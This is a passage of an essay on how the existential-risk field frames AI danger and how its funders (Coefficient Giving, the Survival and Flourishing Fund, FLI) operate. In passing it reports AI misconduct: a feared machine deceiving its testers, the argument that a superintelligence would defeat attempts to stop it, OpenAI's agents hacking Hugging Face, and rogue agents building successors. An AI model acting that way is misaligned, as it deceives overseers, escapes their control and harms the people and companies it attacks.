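Colleagues took up the phrase "existential hope" to describe an attitude. In a forum post announcing the report *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, the writer suggested that MIRI was trying to reduce existential risk and the Cambridge centre to increase existential hope. In *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)* (2018), Sandberg wished his blog's readers a disposition to look for good futures, and admitted that "monumental problems" lay ahead. His final report on FHI describes Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* as a study of existential hope and perhaps "a hopeful coda" to the institute's research.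 The phrase sounds awkward outside the field, where "existential" makes people think of despair, and it has never become as famous as the paperclip thought experiment.

Other researchers preferred words that engineers and emergency planners already used. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) uses the term "AI existential safety", and *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes prevention, response and resilience as three layers of defence. A disaster has to start, grow to a global scale and reach every group of people before it can kill everybody. Governments can try to prevent the first step, respond in time to stop the second, and make communities resilient enough to survive the third. If each defence independently stopped nine disasters in ten, one in a thousand would get through all three.

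The paper appeared on 24 January 2020, the day after China locked down Wuhan. Its approach changed what researchers study as well as the words they use. To find out how a disaster could reach the last survivors, they have to study food stocks, remote islands and recovery, as well as the laboratory where the trouble began. This partly addresses Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the field listed hazards and neglected vulnerability. The approach is also easier to justify to a minister, because a country with good vaccines and full grain stores benefits even if the experts have overestimated the danger.

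The writers hid very little by using softer words, which mainly drew attention to remedies. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues put human extinction in their title. Burden defines existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally serious as extinction. In an interview for Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the Cambridge centre's leaders, defined existential risk as a threat that might wipe out humanity. According to Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, Beard, a researcher at the centre, divided the work into finding the most likely dangers, working out remedies and getting people to adopt them, with the centre doing the first two and advocating the third.

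#### Bostrom on speed

Bostrom's emphasis changed in substance as well as tone. In a 2026 paper, he judged the best time to launch a superintelligence mainly by the interests of people already alive. He compared the launch to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it, because everyone now living will otherwise die of something.

Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if a safe one cures ageing. If launching it kills everybody at once with probability p, their life expectancy after a launch is 1,400 × (1 − p) years, which is more than 40 as long as p is below about 97%. Under Bostrom's fuller models, which allow for progress in safety research and for people who value extra centuries less than the next few decades, some delay is often best. In many cases he recommended moving quickly until such a system was within reach, then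 pausing briefly before using it fully. He also warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Critics who accuse Bostrom of promoting catastrophism have to account for this paper, in which he argues that a high risk of catastrophe may be worth taking. But his conclusion depends on leaving out future generations, whose enormous numbers led him to put safety before speed in *Astronomical Waste*. The calculation also assumes that most people would accept a large chance of dying soon in return for a small chance of living for a very long time, though few people make that choice when a doctor offers it.

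### Baum on bad information

Seth Baum, the head of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, thought the field had to protect the debate as well as choose its words. In 2018 he published two papers about how people might mislead the public over superintelligence. In the institute's *October Newsletter* he compared the subject to global warming. He wrote that both dangers came largely from highly profitable industries, but that many scholars had studied how people argue about the climate and hardly any how they argue about AI.

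*Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (Baum 2018) considers how people with something to gain might use doubt about superintelligence. Baum's model was the tobacco industry's campaign against regulation, which fossil fuel companies later copied. He saw only hints of this tactic among AI companies at the time. The AI industry's political spending in 2026 suggests that he was right about companies putting money into politics but less right about what they would use it to say, since much of it went on warnings about China and attacks on particular politicians.

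The second paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), reprinted in the volume *AI and the Singularity*, proposes remedies. Baum relied on experiments in which people read a story about a fire started by volatile chemicals and then learned there had been no chemicals. They could repeat the correction, but they still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story. Because human memory doesn't overwrite a mistake as a computer does, Baum advised people to prevent false claims from spreading, beginning with celebrities, journalists and scholars who have large audiences. He put the laboratories that might build a superintelligence among the most important audiences and thought the public might matter less.

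His clearest example of misinformation was Steven Pinker's remark that he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence and that the idea was barely coherent. A survey had found 45 such projects, including one at Harvard, where Pinker teaches. The correction was fair, and later developments have supported it.

Baum's definition of misinformation was much too wide, however. It included claims that had not been shown to be false but might turn out to be. He applied it to an open disagreement about testing, in which Bostrom feared that a machine would learn to deceive its testers before they noticed it was dangerous, while the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expected testers to notice the danger first. Baum reasoned that one of them must be wrong about any given system, and that the mistaken view would be misinformation. He tried to be even-handed, and the same rule would cover an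 exaggerated forecast of doom. But if the losing side of every scientific dispute has been spreading misinformation, the word no longer distinguishes liars from honest researchers who were wrong.

If corrections rarely erase a vivid story, as the experiments suggest, the careful qualifications in Bostrom's book could not do much to limit what readers took from its fable of the sparrows and the owl. Researchers who want the public to hold a more moderate view than a fable conveys would do better not to begin with one.

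### MIRI goes public

While others looked for calmer words, MIRI's staff decided that calm language was part of the problem. MIRI had spent most of its history on mathematical research into how to build a safe AI, but it changed course in 2023, the year of Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*. Early in 2024 it announced that its first priority was now to persuade governments to agree to an international halt, its second was to explain the danger to a wide audience, and its third was research. Its leaders had concluded that the research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe.

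In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argue that companies train modern AI systems rather than design them part by part, so nobody can choose exactly what such a system will want. Training rewards behaviour that looks right, and many different inner goals could produce the same behaviour. In their view, a system much cleverer than people would pursue whatever goals it ended up with, use resources that people need to live, and defeat any attempt to stop it. They propose a treaty to ban work towards superintelligence everywhere and put large collections of advanced chips under international supervision.

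The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents extinction as certain if anyone builds a superintelligence. The world's survival for another ten years without one would therefore not prove Yudkowsky and Soares wrong. In the surveys and tournaments, by contrast, even worried specialists usually gave extinction by AI less than one chance in ten. Someone who accepts those lower estimates will regard the title as a clear case of catastrophism. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that they are reporting what they believe, and that a softer title would have been dishonest.

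Soares also made a tactical case for speaking about extinction without apology. He argued in 2025 that people who mention it with embarrassment teach their listeners to find it embarrassing, while those who speak of it as an ordinary, serious matter usually get a serious hearing. Price had described the same discomfort in his taxi, but he tried to overcome it by making the subject respectable.

#### Lawmakers in 2026

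The best evidence that the book reached politicians comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes in thezvi that reading it convinced Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, of the danger. Mowshowitz thinks it prepared Casar and others to react when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He concludes that "Eliezer Yudkowsky's methods work". Soares told the magazine *Intelligencer* that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In September 2026 he arranged a meeting with one member of Congress, and about six came through the room, asking how much time was left and what they should do. It seemed to him the first time they had asked such questions.

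Those meetings show that MIRI now has an audience. They are weaker evidence that the book had an effect, because it had been on sale for a year before MIRI began to gain this access. Data from the pollster David Shor, which Mowshowitz reprints, also suggest that the book's influence was limited. Shor found that the importance of AI to voters rose as much in one week of September news as it had in the whole previous year. That year began at about the time the book came out, so it included the book's success as a bestseller and twelve months of publicity.

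Coxon's warning filled the news that week with open alarm. Unlike Yudkowsky, he had worked at one of the companies until shortly before he spoke. Other insiders have since added to the alarm. Robert O'Callahan, an engineer, resigned from Google that month because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already advancing too quickly.

The Senate hearing that followed, on attacks by rogue AI agents, suggests that lawmakers respond to more than one kind of language. The witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for stark predictions, and the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour. Nobody from MIRI testified. According to an observer's notes, senators understood the idea of AI systems building their successors, and one asked whether to make it illegal. The observer added that the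 senators did not necessarily go as far as extinction, but spoke of models that people could no longer control and of damage and deaths.

That is a demand for quite drastic action, made in the language of incidents and safety. MIRI's campaigners can say that a senator would never have considered such a ban without years of blunt warnings, while the testers can say that he considered it because an AI had broken into a real company. Both could be right, and the hearing can't show how much the warnings and the break-in each contributed.

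### What each side counts as success

Some research supports the advocates of gentler language, though less than they sometimes suppose. Pinker complained in *Enlightenment Now* that few writers on technological risk had thought about the psychological effects of "the drumbeat of doom", which was unfair to Hughes. Pinker cited a survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the future looked grim and that they had to concentrate on looking after themselves and those they loved.

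Randle and Eckersley (2015), who ran that survey, reported more in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* than Pinker used. About half of respondents agreed with the gloomy statement, but almost 80% agreed that people needed to transform their way of life to create a better future. Many must have agreed with both, which shows that fear and a wish to act can go together. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, a hostile reply to Pinker, also disputes the image of a drumbeat. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether warnings made anyone gloomy, since gloomy people may find warnings easier to believe.

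The Seismic Foundation's researchers offer better evidence for the gentler approach, because they found that messages about extinction had not produced lasting campaigns. Shor's polling fits that finding. In September, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but AI ranked only 22nd among 39 issues, about level with crime. A larger share, 80%, thought AI likely to cause widespread job losses. Whether or not Yudkowsky and Soares were the ones who persuaded people of the danger, they have not given most of them a reason to vote differently.

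People who share MIRI's fears raise a different objection. A government that comes to believe AI is the most powerful technology in history may decide to build it first, probably for its armed forces. Some of these people kept quiet in public for years for that reason. The best evidence for their caution is Sam Altman's remark that Yudkowsky did more than anyone to speed up human-level AI, although Altman enjoys provoking him. At the hearing, one senator argued that there was no real race because China's rulers would stop any AI they could not control, while another replied that China was not concerned with human life. Alarm could push a country towards a treaty or an arms race, depending on which senator's argument is more persuasive.

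Much of the disagreement comes from wanting different laws. Researchers who want safety tests, incident reports and legal liability need the trust of officials and a few committees, and a reputation for wild claims could lose them that trust. MIRI wants every major power to stop at once, and quiet advice is very unlikely to achieve that. It therefore needs the public to be frightened, though that fear may hinder a think tank drafting rules on incident reports.

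Nobody in the dispute has properly tested the two approaches, for example by giving similar groups of lawmakers the blunt message and the moderate one and comparing what they do a year later. Each side relies instead on its own meetings and polls. Individual researchers can be judged more simply, by whether they say what they believe. A researcher who expects extinction but talks only about resilience is misleading the audience, and so is one who puts the chance at one in a hundred but borrows MIRI's title. By that standard, Yudkowsky's bluntness is honest even if his estimate is badly wrong, so critics should attack the estimate.

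## How the funders responded

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance and policy, often came across wrong guesses about what it would fund and why. In late 2024 he posted corrections on the Effective Altruism Forum. Most were aimed at rationalists and effective altruists, many of whom thought Open Philanthropy was too timid about AI, and a few at outsiders, some of whom thought it was funding a panic about AI. Large donors in the field still face both complaints, and a grant that addresses one often prompts the other.

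### Muehlhauser's corrections

Muehlhauser told outsiders that AI was a minority of the funder's work and that far more money had gone to global health. He described himself and his colleagues as "generally big fans of technological progress", and pointed to their grants for scientific research and his essay on the benefits of the industrial revolution. He made an exception for a few technologies, such as nuclear weapons, engineered germs and superhuman AI, which he thought too dangerous for companies to release first and fix later.

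Cari Tuna made a similar case to Forbes India, using nuclear power as an analogy. She said that early accidents led the United States to regulate nuclear power almost out of existence, and that more thoughtful rules beforehand might have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. On this view, safety work protects a useful industry from the backlash after a disaster. Technology optimists could accept that argument, although they often cite nuclear power as a good invention stifled by fear.

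Muehlhauser also wrote that his colleagues were very unsure how large the danger from AI is, which form of it is most worrying, and when it might arrive. He said they had therefore spent most of their AI money on training people and on basic research, such as Epoch AI's data, and less on groups that push for particular measures. The big grants to Redwood and Epoch fit that description. But a funder can be sincerely unsure about the danger and still fill the field with people who feel certain of it.

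He answered the charge of buying a consensus by saying that his team spent almost no time advocating policies and instead paid many groups, which often wanted opposite things, to develop and debate ideas. He said Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with its basic premises, including some who doubted that AI could cause a global catastrophe. That would be good evidence against a manufactured consensus, but he gave only one example of such a doubter and did not estimate how much money the doubters received.

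When readers asked how often Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticised AI companies, Muehlhauser shared a list compiled by a colleague. It included two writers from Future Perfect, a section of Vox. After a reader queried this, he admitted that Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect. Outsiders' maps of the network probably contain mistakes too, since even Open Philanthropy's own employees got this wrong.

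He was blunter about AI companies than critics who suspect an alliance with them might expect. He thought the leading ones were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and that people should celebrate and protect whistleblowers. He wanted his grantees to criticise the companies more often. He added that some groups he had helped to fund were proposing rules that nearly every leading AI company opposed.

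In another post, written before the incidents of 2026, Muehlhauser compared his views with Yudkowsky's. Since 2010 his own reasoning had led him to believe that if anyone built superintelligence under anything like present conditions, probably everyone would die or lose most of their power. He became more agnostic when he gave weight to what other thoughtful people believed. He thought he and Yudkowsky differed mainly over how confident anyone can be about technologies that nobody yet understands. He also wanted people as sure as Yudkowsky to argue their case loudly, because he saw a lack of political will as the greatest obstacle to action.

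This gives some support to critics who think doomers run the grantmaking, because an official who chose grants on AI policy privately leaned towards something close to MIRI's slogan. But he disclosed that view and his doubts about it under his own name, and he did not spend the money as though the slogan were certain.

He also argued that loud warnings could achieve only so much while the evidence was unclear and AI failures had killed so few people. He credited most of the concrete progress to dozens of people working for years, mostly out of sight. His examples of progress were the network of government AI safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies' own safety policies, export controls on chips, and some technical research.

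The examples are better evidence of who did the work than of what made it possible. Britain set up the first AI safety institute in 2023, after the pause letter and the statement on extinction had received wide press coverage. Export controls on chips had strong support from politicians who worry more about China than about rogue AI. Muehlhauser acknowledged that public argument might be necessary, and that earlier writing on AI risk had influenced many of the people doing the quiet work. He also had a stake in the question, because his team mostly funded that quiet work.

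### What Good Ventures stopped funding

Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, paid for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. In June 2024 it announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one programme, and that it no longer planned to add new causes in the near term. It said that it had expanded quickly, that each new subject took up its leaders' time and energy, and that they wanted to concentrate on strategies they believed in more strongly. Good Ventures took responsibility for the decision, saying that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it, and accepted that it was probably passing up good opportunities.

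It did not name the sub-causes. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said that his staff had hoped to explore whether digital minds could matter morally, but that Good Ventures would not fund the work. Forum members who knew of the cuts said they also covered the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as shrimp.

Answering questions on the forum, Moskovitz wrote that research on digital minds encouraged people to think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He later withdrew part of that comment, saying that readers had misunderstood it. He also thought "PR risk" too narrow a name for his concern, because a controversial grant took up his energy and attention, caused him stress and reduced his political influence, as well as harming his reputation.

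The donor, whose critics accuse him of funding science fiction, dropped one subject partly because it sounded like science fiction. The cuts did not reflect less alarm about AI, though. Another forum member pointed out that most of the past year's bad press had concerned work Good Ventures meant to keep funding, such as its grants on extinction risk from AI.

Moskovitz has given an example relevant to the maps critics draw of donors' networks. In 2019 his foundation made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin. Many people in the city still blamed him for Boudin, and a public correction helped only a little. He concluded that people hold donors responsible for everything their money leads to, however many others made decisions along the way. He had once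 suggested funding an independent body to make the controversial grants, but his staff talked him out of it because he would still be held responsible.

He decided to explain less because he thought every extra detail gave critics another point to attack. The critics he had in mind were mostly effective altruists who wanted to debate where he had drawn the line. His decision is understandable after the hours he had spent answering strangers, but it makes suspicion worse. Applicants who don't know where the line is will stay well away from it, and outsiders can't tell whether a donor is short of time or avoiding a subject.

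Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the rationalist forum LessWrong, had lost funding and was the fiercest critic of the decision. He called it a blacklist and said an organisation with the wrong associations could no longer get money, even for work in areas Good Ventures still supported. Moskovitz did not really deny this, but said he had tried finer distinctions first and they had not worked well enough.

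In October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was again willing to fund research on digital minds, and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case.

### A new name and a shorter list of grants

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, the same month David Sacks attacked its "propaganda money". The leadership team had been discussing the change since February and had already hired a naming agency, so he did not cause it. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that people treated the old name as a synonym for Good Ventures, although a growing share of the money came from other donors. In mathematics, a coefficient multiplies whatever is next to it, as the staff hope to multiply the effect of a gift.

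The old name had also stood for unusual openness. In the early years, the staff published notes of nearly every conversation with an expert, and even wrote about the possible drawbacks of people they had just hired. The head of communications wrote that this transparency "didn't scale well". The new website replaces the central grants database with a page for each fund, which lists a selection of grants and the donors who agree to be named.

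For anyone trying to test the charges against the funder, the loss of the grants database matters more than the change of name. When forum members argued over whether Open Philanthropy funded anybody on the American right, one of them ran a spreadsheet of all its 2024 grants through a chatbot. Checking Muehlhauser's claim about hundreds of sceptical grantees also requires a full list, because staff choosing which grants to feature will naturally pick the ones they are proud of.

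Other donors make the organisation less dependent on one couple. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put total giving in 2025 at over $1 billion, up more than 50% from 2024. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS (2026), Tuna said that over $200 million of that, about a fifth, came from people other than herself and Moskovitz. In 2024 the share was nearer 15%. Habryka guessed in 2024 that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, but he left out gifts that other donors would have made anyway.

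Those donors' largest joint projects have little to do with AI. One is a $125 million fund to reduce lead poisoning, and another has $120 million to speed up economic growth and scientific progress. This spending seems inconsistent with the charge that they want to stop technology.

In the essay announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) took credit for having "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security", beginning in 2015. Critics like Nirit Weiss-Blatt make much the same claim as an accusation. Berger's defence is that competing companies profit at once from making AI more capable, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on other people, so companies will spend too little on safety unless someone else pays. This is a standard economic argument for philanthropy, and it doesn't require a high probability of extinction.

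Neither account of the change mentions effective altruism, the movement from which the organisation grew. Berger was franker in an interview the following year.

### Berger's defence

Berger told Ben Smith, the editor of Semafor, that the effective altruist label now had "a lot of baggage". He still believed in using reason and evidence to do as much good as possible, and his organisation still funded much of the movement, but many of his staff came from outside it. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, also reports that Berger joined to work on global health and was a little sceptical of the interest in AI. Holden Karnofsky was not convinced at first either.

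By September 2026 he thought the early grants on AI safety had "aged really well". Redwood Research, which had just helped to investigate the Hugging Face hack, would not exist without philanthropy. He recalled that the original case for funding AI safety was that AI had a low probability of an enormous effect, and said that things his colleagues had predicted years ago were now happening. He is right that they saw the importance of AI early. The hack also confirms their worry that AI agents might do harm nobody intended. But it is little evidence about extinction, and the low probability in the original argument is still a guess.

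Berger wanted philanthropists to build expertise before governments were ready to regulate, partly because government AI institutes had struggled to keep their staff. He said regulators might later hire the people donors had trained. The critics in Politico saw the same path from a donor's payroll to a government office as the problem with the fellows in Congress.

He also defended strange causes, such as the welfare of shrimp. He accepted that seeming weird has drawbacks, but thought philanthropy exists partly for causes that have a strong ethical argument and lack majority support. This is nearly the opposite of Cremer and Kemp's demand that citizens have a say in what the field recommends. His argument works well for malaria nets, which force nothing on anybody, but is weaker for AI policy, where a donor's grantees may help write rules that bind everyone, including the majority who were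 not consulted.

Berger has at least argued the point in public. In July 2026, at an event described in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he discussed AI fortunes and democracy with Rob Reich, a political theorist who has written a book on the role of philanthropy in democracy. When Smith asked why Coefficient Giving did not spend more on protecting American democracy, Berger said that it spent some money on this, but that the cause was less neglected than others.

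### Too timid and too close

Smith called Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives, and Berger replied that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He said Coefficient Giving had no personal stake in the quarrel between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that its interests overlapped with those of OpenAI's foundation.

The suspicion is strongest among people who fear AI more than Berger does. One of them wrote on a forum that Open Philanthropy was reluctant to fund anyone who tried to stop the AI companies, and that its leaders' friendships at Anthropic were probably a bigger conflict of interest than Moskovitz's investment. Early in 2025, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna put it, she and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle so that any large profit would go to charity. They can no longer profit personally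 from those shares, but their giving can still grow with Anthropic's value, and the move does not address the friendships.

Habryka argued that concern for reputation had led Open Philanthropy to fund only people unlikely to say anything strange, annoy a potential ally or embarrass Moskovitz. He said it would never state such a rule, so applicants had to guess it from who lost their grants. He listed groups that had shaped the field but that he thought could no longer get money, including MIRI, FHI and, with less confidence, Redwood. He was wrong about Redwood, which received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. FHI had closed by then.

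Another critic on the same thread had less sympathy for the rationalists but was just as disappointed. The critic had seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain people who wanted to explain the danger plainly to policymakers, on the grounds that they were too inexperienced and might do harm. It had also steered talented people towards testing models and drafting companies' voluntary safety policies, which the critic blamed on too much trust in the companies. The critic doubted that anyone deep in Open Philanthropy's circle would have organised the 2023 statement on extinction. That is a poor example, because Open Philanthropy had funded the group that gathered the signatures. The critic conceded that some of the gatekeeping might have prevented mistakes.

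Muehlhauser had to concede only one point, about politics. In his corrections, he described work with conservative audiences as urgent and neglected, and said he regularly recommended it to "several funders". After a reader noticed that he had not named Good Ventures among them, he confirmed that Good Ventures did not think itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. He maintained that money was available elsewhere and that good applicants were scarce. Habryka thought the funders were partly responsible for that scarcity, because few people start an organisation that the largest donor will not support.

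Warnings of catastrophe that come mostly from one side of politics are easier for the other side to dismiss. Muehlhauser said that most people working on AI policy leaned left. A donor who avoided the political right to protect his reputation would add to that imbalance and strengthen Sacks's claim that the alarm is a partisan project.

### Tallinn's method

Jaan Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where recommenders, mostly people from the field, estimate how much good each extra dollar would do for each applicant as its grant grows. Tallinn similarly estimates how much he values letting each recommender allocate the next dollar. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the money, the recommenders discuss the results and revise their numbers, and Tallinn can make final adjustments.

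An applicant therefore needs only one or two enthusiastic recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows how this worked for MIRI, which was to receive $1.6 million. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, both sat on the main panel, which recommended only $46,000. The rest came from a panel on freedom, whose members included Zvi Mowshowitz. All but $215,000 of the total was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give.

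The fund's 2025 round totaled $34.3 million. Of that, $7.7 million, or 22%, was to go to six groups that press for limits on AI or warn the public about it: MIRI, the AI Futures Project, the AI Policy Institute, Palisade Research, Encode, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The fund also backed safeguards against engineered germs, a forecasting site, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that got $777,000.

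Tallinn also set up a fairness panel for work on AI that helps people with little power, which is close to what AI ethics researchers want. It recommended $1.8 million, slightly less than its planned minimum, while the freedom panel recommended $14 million, more than three times its planned maximum. By that measure, fairness got about 5% of the money. Applications marked as relevant to fairness received 42%, but the applicants chose the label themselves, and most of them also marked their work as relevant to freedom.

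The fund publishes each grant's amount and the panel that backed it, along with the names of nine of its twelve recommenders. It gives the purpose of nearly every grant only as "general support". The newsletter *amuse* argued that a network had promoted Coxon's resignation, citing figures for Encode and the AI Futures Project that match the fund's list.

People at the fund do not seem worried about sounding like doomers. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) encourages people to apply for the 2026 round, in which Shapira was a recommender. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. The piece quotes Tallinn's warning that practically everyone under 60 is personally at risk, and lists measures he would like to see, including certificates for large data centres, speed limits on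 training, liability laws and global off switches. Tallinn also funds work that assumes advanced AI will be built anyway, such as hardware that can shut itself down.

### The Future of Life Institute as campaigner

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives grants and runs its own campaigns. Its homepage in late 2026 listed projects including a safety index, a Pro-Human AI Declaration, a Pro-Human Assembly, and a campaign called Protect What's Human. FLI has also offered grants to religious groups for work on advanced AI. These grants bring in people very different from the transhumanists whom Cremer and Kemp think have too much influence over the field, although a donor that pays a congregation to discuss AI also gains an audience for its concerns there.

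None of those project names refers to extinction. On its homepage, FLI talks about keeping the future human and making sure that AI benefits everyone. FLI may have learned from the same evidence as the Seismic Foundation's researchers, who found that messages about death did not keep people engaged. It may also want allies who care more about jobs, children or faith than about superintelligence. Despite these softer slogans, FLI is the funder that campaigns most openly and that helped pay influencers to warn about superintelligence.

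Vitalik Buterin has publicly criticised FLI's turn to politics, but he gave his coins without conditions, so he can do no more than criticise. Moskovitz and Tuna kept enough control to stop funding whole subjects, and Tallinn still decides the final amounts. Giving without conditions protects the recipient if a donor becomes nervous, but it also means that nobody outside FLI can restrain it by withholding money.

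### What each approach answers

The table compares the three funders by who decides, what they publish, what they mostly pay for and what they avoid.

| | Coefficient Giving | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Its staff, within limits set by donors | Recommenders, then Tallinn | Its own leaders |
| What it publishes about grants | Selected grants and willing donors, fund by fund | Most grants, with amounts and the panels that backed them | Grant programmes, beside its own campaigns |
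| What it mostly pays for on AI | Research, training, policy groups | Small safety groups, including some that want a halt | Campaigns, policy work and other groups |
| What it avoids | Campaigning in its own name; subjects that cost its main donors too much trouble | Relying on agreement among its advisers | Relying on new donations |

Coefficient Giving has the best reply to the charge that donors inflate the danger. Its officials talk about uncertainty and low probabilities, and most of its money goes to other causes. Its reply to the charge that donors manufactured the field is weaker, because it boasts of starting the field and now makes the grants harder to count.

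Tallinn's grants are hard to explain as a way of making money, because he is a large shareholder in Anthropic and funds MIRI's campaign for a halt that would destroy much of the value of his shares. But he has no good reply to critics who fear drastic measures, since his list of things to build includes global off switches. FLI has a strong answer to complaints about timidity, and its campaigns against the leading companies make it unlikely to be serving their interests. But it has given critics more grounds than the other two funders have for claiming that donors pay for persuasion.

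The same groups often take money from more than one of these donors. Tallinn and Coefficient Giving have both funded the Tarbell Center's journalists and the training scheme now called MATS, so the funding is less varied than the table suggests. Still, having a second donor helped the people whom Moskovitz dropped. Habryka's Lightcone was to receive $1.3 million from Tallinn's fund in 2025, $500,000 of it as a matching pledge. Habryka, who has fiercely criticized Moskovitz's caution, now depends partly on Tallinn, and both donors were early investors in Anthropic.
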